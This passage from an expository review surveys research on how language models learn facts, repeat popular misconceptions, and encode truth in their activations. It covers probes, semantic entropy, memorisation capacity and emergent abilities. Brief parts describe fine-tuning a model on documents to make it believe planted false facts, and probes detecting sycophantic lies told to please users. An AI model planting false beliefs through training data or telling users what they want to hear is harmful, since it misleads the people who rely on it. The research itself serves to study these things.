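Pairwise scores are reliable here because only one false answer is possible. Random errors did much less damage. With four random errors for every right answer, a model that copied frequencies would give the right answer a 20 per cent share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1 per cent.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in ordinary pretraining, too, how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship emerges early. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts ended up almost evenly split between the two. A version of GPT-2, for example, gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41.

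Models do use other clues when sources conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them, each in a different style. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both sets, then checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability. It favoured newspaper style over the style of a novel 63.9 per cent of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5 per cent of the time. The newspaper version won about as often when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test sentences. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

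The spelling result suggests a link between misspellings and false statements. If careless writers make more of both, a misspelled word is evidence that the claims around it are false. But the effect was uneven, with models favouring well-spelled claims 74.5 per cent of the time for birth dates and only 48.1 per cent for university subjects.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers. For some people, additional biographies agreed with one group of newspapers much more often than with the other. The model then favoured that group's claims about different people, who had no additional biographies. It could also learn to favour issues of a single newspaper according to whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

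The model does more than count how often each claim appears, because it uses a source's record on some facts to weigh that source's claims about others. But that record is only how often the source agrees with the majority. When Li and colleagues made most of the additional biographies support the novels, the model's preference for newspapers reversed. A model trained on text in which reliable sources were outnumbered could learn to give them less weight. The experiments used fine-tuning on invented people, so they don't show that the original preference arose this way during pretraining.

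A model can also benefit from tracking reliability if falsehoods tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a set of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen.

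Training a model on false text doesn't always make it accept that text as true in every context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents written as if false facts were true, such as the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot. A tag before each document stated the false fact. At a suitable learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the model came to accept a false fact when the tag was present but was no more likely than before to accept it without the tag. At two higher rates, it accepted the fact without the tag too. The same documents can therefore teach a model either to write consistently from a false premise or to believe the premise, depending on the learning rate.

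### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of falsehoods that people repeat, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely continuations of a text because people often write them. Krestnikov describes his consistent false rules as a controlled version of the same problem. People who are wrong about what happens when you smash a mirror mostly give the same answer, just as people who are wrong about Australia's capital mostly name Sydney.

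The best model in the original study gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-3's score fell from 37.0 per cent at 350 million parameters to 20.4 per cent at 175 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

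Part of this decline came from the scoring. An answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, so "I have no comment" and empty repetition both passed. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave more informative answers, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they couldn't avoid the question.

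The choice of questions could also have exaggerated the trend, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly. However, another family of models, which they hadn't used to select questions, showed a similar decline. Lin and colleagues also changed a few words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on these questions, so size was improving their general knowledge while making them more likely to repeat myths.

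Lin and colleagues expected this pattern to continue if models were only made larger, since a model that fits its training text better should also reproduce common mistakes better. But in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report that scores now seem to rise with size, even among base models. On a new version that offers one true and one false answer, the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

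Evans and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to post-training. Base models still scored well below chat models that did equally well on tests of general ability. Post-training doesn't explain why larger base models stopped getting worse. Larger models may have become better at recognising when a question calls for a factual answer instead of folklore. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have read the answers. Evans and colleagues say they don't know whether the trend among base models holds when the models write their own answers.

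Recent tests of misconceptions give mixed results, partly because they use different models and questions. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered all ten questions about misconceptions in medical imaging, and GPT-5.4 answered nine. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions with built-in claims, some true and some false. GPT-5 Mini, with minimal reasoning, was accurate on 67.2 per cent of the false claims but did no better on the true ones, so a tendency to accept built-in claims doesn't fully explain its errors. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, improved from 41.0 to 60.7 per cent on false claims when it reasoned before answering.

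Even within a single training run, a model doesn't steadily get better at separating what is true from what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved during pretraining. They showed each version labelled examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, while results on ordinary tests stayed stable. Across the study's tests, larger models relied on superficial patterns less often, but they too sometimes went back to them.

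These swings are hard to explain as a model losing and regaining facts. In Wen and colleagues' examples, a statement sounded true exactly when it was true, so the examples fit both the task of judging truth and the task of judging how true a statement sounds. A version that called the statement about Mercury false might have had the relevant fact but answered according to how the statement sounded.

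## Whether models represent truth separately from likelihood

A wrong answer about Mercury doesn't show whether the model represents the correct fact. To find out, researchers look at the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when turning a text into next-token probabilities.

### How a probe works

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers run true and false statements through a model and record the list at one layer and one token, often the full stop. They then train a simple classifier to predict which statements are true. The classifier is usually linear:

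p(true) = σ(**θ** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** is the list of activations, **θ** is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each statement's activations lie along it. The probe doesn't change the language model. Neuroscientists decode brain scans with similar classifiers, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but researchers can read every artificial neuron in a language model exactly.

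If a probe does well on new statements, the activations must contain information that correlates with the labels. But the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about truth. If the true statements are also more likely as text, a probe could succeed by detecting likelihood. Researchers therefore test probes on other kinds of statements, compare them with classifiers that see only the text, and change the activations to see whether the output changes too. They often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

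### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a probe without telling it which statements were true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained the probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The other term penalises hedging, since the probe could otherwise meet that condition by giving both statements 0.5. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The misleading prompt changed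 the model's answers without removing the information the probe used.

This method checks only for coherence between opposite answers, so a probe that consistently swapped true and false would do equally well. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose without labelled examples. A probe that tracked popular belief would also pass, because people who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method finds a prominent difference between the paired statements, which need not be knowledge.

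Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect a model to represent whether a statement is true. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to explain that this is an old misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that distinguishes the two sentences can better predict what follows.

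They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy was between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. When they showed one of the models a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, its accuracy was only 54 per cent. The probability of a sentence predicted its truth poorly, because it also depends on the sentence's length and on how common its words are.

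However, most of the false statements came from randomly swapping in a property of something else. One was that the whale has a long, tubular snout and digs for termites. That error is closer to calling Vienna the capital of Australia than to calling Sydney the capital, so a probe that detected only implausibility would have caught it.

### When the likely ending is false

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to separate truth from likelihood by adding "not" to simple statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country that Llama-2-70B considers most probable is France, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements, the likelier ones therefore tended to be false:

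| Type of statement | Correlation between probability and truth |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| "The city of … is not in …" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| "The Spanish word … does not mean …" | −0.89 |

A probe that tracked only likelihood would get most of the negated statements wrong. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on likelihood, using 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either a model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. This probe did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some sets where likelihood and truth diverge.

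Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones transferred much better. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement share almost no words, so the probes can't have relied on vocabulary.

Activations separate truth from likelihood only at some layers. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations, as if the network represented only that Paris and France go together. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and eventually they lined up. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same kind of reversal. Probes trained on plain statements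 at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, but probes trained at the middle layers transferred well. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on ordinary statements while detecting association instead of truth.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used these directions. They gave it a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, and shifted its activations along the probe's direction. A score of 0 meant the shift had no effect, and 1 meant the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting false statements towards TRUE and 0.97 for shifting true statements towards FALSE. The likelihood direction scored 0.70 and 0.54.

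The truth direction had more influence, but the likelihood direction also had a good deal. The test used only plain Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. Negated statements would have separated the two better.

These experiments give good evidence that large models represent more than how likely a sentence is to appear in text. As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, the experiments don't separate truth from what people generally believe, because all the statements tested were uncontroversial. A model that represented what most writers say about Paris, and could also process negation correctly, would pass every test.

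### How text prediction could produce a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, proposes a reason training would create a truth direction. According to their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

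Their evidence from real text is that events labelled false cluster in the same news articles. Of 71,274 event mentions, 2.09 per cent were labelled false. If the labels were independent, two mentions in the same article would both be labelled false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, so when one mention is labelled false, the chance that another in the same article is too rises from about 2 to about 4 per cent. This link is weak, as one label carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about another. It may be much stronger on pages devoted to conspiracy theories.

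Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether such a link could be enough by training small transformers on four-token sequences, each containing a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "Australia's capital, Canberra, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first attribute was correct must give the right second attribute a probability of about 0.5 every time, and its average loss is 5.49 bits. A model that uses the first attribute to tell which kind of sequence it is in has no loss on the true sequences and 9 bits on the random ones, for an average of 4.5 bits. It saves 0.99 bits. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches

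H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer transformer learned in two phases. It first memorised the facts, within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but still predicted a correct second attribute even after an incorrect first one. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after a false attribute. This second phase came later when false sequences were rarer and did not occur when there were none.

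The simplest version of the network adds the vectors for the subject and the attribute. Training shapes these vectors so that a subject and its usual attribute partly cancel out, while a mismatched pair leaves a longer vector. A normalisation step then scales all the sums to the same length, which makes the next prediction more confident after a match than after a mismatch.

"True" in this task means only that the attribute usually follows the subject. If most of the text named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same circuit would treat Canberra as the mismatch. False attributes are also always improbable here, so we could equally say that the circuit detects surprise. The toy task explains why a model would track whether the text so far agrees with what it has memorised. It can't show that models represent truth separately from likelihood, which requires cases like the negated statements.

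Ravfogel and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with two to nine layers, on pairs of English sentences that were both true or both false, and these models went through the same two phases. They then tested Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, with sentences about which languages people speak. It gave the correct final word of a sentence a probability 4.55 times higher after two true sentences than after two false ones. A model that simply continued a pattern of wrong answers would do the same. But shifting the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences, which suggests that the truth direction contributes to the effect.

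### Familiar subjects

A model can also use the cruder signal of whether it recognises the subject. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features in the model Gemma 2 that correspond to known entities and suppress refusals, and that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5. This signal should help with people the model has never read about, but it helps less when the model recognises a researcher's name and has never seen their birthday.

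Kazei studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, just before it answers or refuses. Pushing its activations in one direction turned most of its wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these became complete refusals. Forcing the model to start with those words worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls whether the model attempts an answer and has little to do with the facts behind it.

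Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that truth probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, correctly or not. They distinguish two kinds of error. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on his strong association with the city, which would have given the right answer to a question about where he studied.

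To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. Of the 8,787 errors that Llama-3-8B made, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were not. They then measured how well various signals could tell each kind of error from correct answers:

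| Signal (AUROC, Llama-3-8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals detect guesses about unfamiliar subjects well. The probability of the answer is useless for detecting associated errors, which would presumably include naming Sydney as Australia's capital. The probe on the last token does somewhat better on these errors, so the activations contain a little information about correctness that the probability lacks, but far too little to rely on.

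Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 per cent of answers about the least popular. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse using examples of unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new ones. The same training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33 per cent of new associated errors.

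One could object that the two groups were bound to differ internally because they were sorted by a feature of the model's internal processing. The researchers answer that changing other parts of the computation, which played no role in the sorting, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

### Confidence and agreement

The probabilities a model gives its answers are an easier signal to obtain, and base models can be well calibrated. OpenAI's paper on why language models hallucinate reprints measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. This would be expected if rewards push probability towards a single best answer, as Wagner and Abend describe.

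In a small post-trained model, the probabilities of the words in an answer are a weak sign of whether it is right. When Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, the model's average probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others. Its five most confident wrong answers all averaged about 0.95, and refusals also scored high, since "I don't know" is easy to write fluently.

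One can instead ask the model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as P(True). *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with six labelled examples in the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) and two kinds of probe each had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Asking this newer model therefore worked about as well as probing it on these simple statements, whereas the model that Azaria and Mitchell had asked directly did little better than chance.

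Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures agreement among a model's own answers. The user asks the same question several times, sampling a new answer each time, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. The semantic entropy is

−Σ p(*C*) log₂ p(*C*),

where p(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. If ten answers give ten different birthdays, the entropy is 3.3 bits, which is a good sign that the model is guessing. If six say Canberra and four say Sydney, it is 0.97 bits. If all ten say Canberra, it is zero.

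But semantic entropy is also zero if all ten answers are Sydney. Samples from one model aren't independent evidence, because an association strong enough to produce an error once can produce it every time. Cheang and colleagues found that methods based on consistency, like probes, do not reliably distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Semantic entropy measures a form of coherence, so it can detect errors only when they vary from one answer to the next.

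### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

A model's activations sometimes contain better information than its answers. One way to measure this is to take pairs of right and wrong answers and count how often the right one scores higher, first using the probabilities the model gives the answers and then using a probe of its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks more pairs correctly.

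In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors more accurately by reading a model's activations at the exact answer tokens, such as "Canberra", instead of at the end of the response. According to a summary by later researchers, they also found that a model may encode the correct answer while writing an incorrect one. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models that used a language model's activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the model's own text did. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

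Neither result requires the model to have computed the right answer and then not output it. A probe that estimates unemployment could learn from its labelled examples to combine information in the activations about a region's industries, wealth and location, which the language model may never have combined itself. This explanation is less convincing when the probe works without labels for the statistic it estimates, and *Revealing economic facts* reports some success at this by training on other statistics.

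### What else a probe might be reading

Many probes are trained to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which is a different task from judging whether a statement is true. A probe can do this by detecting hard questions. To test this, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether a second model would be right. These usually did about as well as probes trained on the second model's own activations, partly because the two models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions.

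When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, each model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions and none in mathematics. A model's activations seem to contain some private information about its own memory, but much of what probes pick up is available to anyone who can judge the question.

Kazei compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words and subject area. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better, which was within the variation between test runs. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two public sets of questions, and most of it remained when the probe was applied across sets. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly, while the reports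 on the other models describe no such training. This training may be why the probe's advantage was larger for Llama, but Kazei didn't test this.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to everything one can learn from the output. Adding them raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions but by less than 0.005 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the signals from the output were already nearly perfect.

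Even probes for the truth of statements may not find one direction that works for every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for different tasks tend to be at right angles, so a probe for one often fails on another. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes limited to the labels "true" and "false" often assign one with high confidence to statements that are neither.

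*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a less pessimistic account. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them, so the model has directions that work across these cases, even if a probe trained on one case may not find them. Transfer to sycophantic lies was worse in chat models than in base models, which suggests that post-training can change how a model represents some falsehoods as well as how often it produces them.

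Truth signals also depend on wording. Haller and colleagues altered statements with typos, stray punctuation and the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*, and trained new probes on the altered versions. The less probable the altered text was under the model, the worse the probes separated true from false. Marks and Tegmark ruled out the idea that the truth signal simply measures how likely a statement is, but the signal is still tied to likelihood, because it is clearer when the statement resembles ordinary text.

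The pattern has two exceptions. Translation into French or Spanish weakened the signal without making the text less probable, and negation did not measurably harm one type of probe. Typos may also weaken the signal by garbling the names that a model needs to identify a fact.

Larger models don't consistently do better on these tests. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and all six in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. But when Haller and colleagues degraded the wording, one type of probe lost accuracy fastest on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest they tested, though P(True) became slightly more robust with size.

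## Whether coherence and factual accuracy arrive together as models grow

Comparing how coherence and factual accuracy improve as models grow can't settle whether they are one ability or two. A single ability should improve both along the same curve, while separate abilities would allow one to improve without the other. But two abilities could also improve together because both need parameters, and one ability could look like two because facts such as birthdays are harder to learn than spelling. The most informative cases are therefore those where something changes one without affecting the other.

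### Coherence in very small models

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a model that "generates coherent paragraphs of text". The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. *TinyStories* (2023) reports that the smallest, with around 125 million, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English.

TinyStories trained small models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote consistent stories several paragraphs long in almost perfect grammar. The small GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters, but it had to cover all the subjects on the web. Writing coherently about dogs, rain and lost toys takes much less capacity, which fits the argument that coherence depends on knowing how things usually behave.

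But the stories are fiction, and no fact about the real world makes it true or false that a girl called Lily lost her ball. GPT-4 graded the stories as a teacher would grade a pupil's, so a model could get top marks without having learned any facts about real people or places.

Knowledge of the real world can even make a text less coherent. Gordon, who worked at a company that used language models to write fiction, describes a story in which Sally has no arms. The narrator runs past three friends, who each wave hello, and then past Sally. GPT-3 gave "waved" a probability of 35 per cent for her too, and sampling picked it. Most people have arms, and the text had set up a pattern of waving. To keep fiction coherent, a model has to follow the facts of the story even when they differ from what is true of people in general, so knowing ordinary facts better doesn't guarantee a more consistent text.

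### The order of learning

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language whose instructions move a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Each training text showed five grids before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The model can get the form wrong by breaking Karel's syntax, or get only the content wrong by writing a well-formed program that sends the robot to the wrong place.

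*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a model learning to write programs that control a robot. Early in training, it produced random instructions. By about halfway, it had the syntax right, but its programs still didn't control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it wrote correct programs for more than 90 per cent of prompts.

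The model learned meaning through the same kind of training that taught it syntax, but meaning took longer, as one would expect if bad syntax and wrong programs are the same kind of error and differ in difficulty. However, the grids in the prompt contained the information the model needed, so it didn't have to remember any particular fact. A program that sends the robot to the wrong square contradicts the text before it, which makes it more like Sally's wave than a wrong birthday.

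Facts about the world seem to come later than grammar too. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, at successive points in its training. It learned linguistic knowledge quickly and reliably, while facts and common sense came more slowly and depended more on the subject matter of the training text. This agrees with Hu, Sosa and Ullman's finding that ungrammatical endings were the first to separate from the others.

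Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used invented biographies to study the later stage more closely. Their models stayed on a plateau before they acquired precise facts about individuals, and hallucinations appeared at the same time as this knowledge. A model that has learned to predict a particular birthplace after a particular name will presumably also predict one confidently after a name it has never seen.

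### How many facts fit in a model

One reason for the delay is that each arbitrary fact takes up some of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), so that they could calculate how many bits of knowledge the training text contained and estimate how many the models had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was itself stored in eight bits. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

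Morris and colleagues (2025) later gave a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for the capacity of GPT-style models, as Bojie Li reports in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). They also found that models memorise their training text until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise.

According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models store 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appears 100 times.

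Founding years make a convenient example. Someone who knows nothing about a university except that it was founded between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 years to choose from, so the right year is worth about 9 bits. Dividing a model's capacity by 9 gives the largest number of founding years it could hold:

| Size of model | Each year seen 1,000 times | Each year seen 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
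| 1 billion parameters | 220 million | 110 million |
| 1 trillion parameters | 220 billion | 110 billion |

These figures are upper limits because they count only the years, not the names that go with them, and assume the model uses no capacity for grammar, reasoning or other facts. A billion-parameter model still appears to have room for every founding year anyone is likely to ask about, but models of that size get many of them wrong because the training text repeats them too rarely. The founding year of a small museum may appear on five web pages, and a model has even less to learn from when a fact is stated only once.

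*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that the number of facts a model could memorise rose linearly with its size, and that facts that appeared infrequently were hard to memorise. A line fitted to models of up to 38 million parameters predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. The paper suggests repeating infrequent facts more often during training. Li cites its estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

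Developers can also influence which facts a model uses its capacity to store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model stored considerably more knowledge when each training text began with the name of its website, such as wikipedia.org. The model had apparently learned which sites were rich in knowledge.

A model that has stored two facts may still fail to combine them. The Communications of the ACM article describes work by Mor Geva's group on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The model has to identify Stevie Wonder in its earlier layers and look up his mother in the remaining ones, so it gets the answer wrong if the first step finishes too late. Adding layers only partly solves this, because larger models still tend to use the first half of their layers for the first step.

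### Skills that compress and facts that don't

Li tested new models by asking them about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by the Linux user group at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the contest but made up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. GPT-4o already wrote fluently and coherently and could produce a plausible list of challenges, but it lacked the real titles.

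To test this on a larger scale, Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some were about when an institution was founded, and others were about a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, affiliation or co-author. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, which makes sense if accuracy is limited by how much a model can store.

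Comparing old and new models of the same size is more informative. On general tests, capability per parameter has doubled about every 3.5 months, so a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. If recall of obscure facts had followed the same trend, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. It actually rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

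Li explains that developers can find more compact ways for models to reason, parse text and follow instructions, but nobody can work out from other knowledge that Hackergame started in 2014, so a model has to store the year to know it.

One of Li's rules for choosing questions may have exaggerated the effect of size. He dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which removed some of the evidence against steady improvement with size. The rule is less likely to explain the flat trend over time.

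This is a clear case of one ability changing without the other, if coherence is one of the skills that compress, which Li assumes but does not test. It is evidence against the view that better language skills bring all kinds of facts with them. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that coherence requires general knowledge, because Li deliberately chose facts that nothing else in a text depends on.

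### Sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. They collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbed steeply, including TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. In DeepMind's Gopher family, only the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, beat chance on TruthfulQA, by more than 20 percentage points. But GPT-3, which Lin and colleagues had used to select the questions, became less truthful with size.

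Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly.

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. If that chance is 0.5, the whole answer is right with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If it is 0.9, the figure is 59 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a biography that states twenty facts:

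| Chance of getting each part right | Five-token answer all right | Twenty-fact biography all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

Counting individual facts shows steady progress throughout the table, but counting only flawless biographies makes models seem to become truthful suddenly between the third row and the last. If models seem to become coherent before they become accurate, part of the gap may therefore come from judging coherence leniently and accuracy strictly. Real errors aren't independent, though. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a dozen facts wrong in one biography, and because errors cluster this way, more biographies have no errors than the table shows.

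Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate, because some users need an answer that is right in every part or right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4 per cent. The standard is harder to meet than it looks, since a model with a 99.9 per cent chance of answering correctly each time has only a 90 per cent chance of doing so a hundred times in a row.

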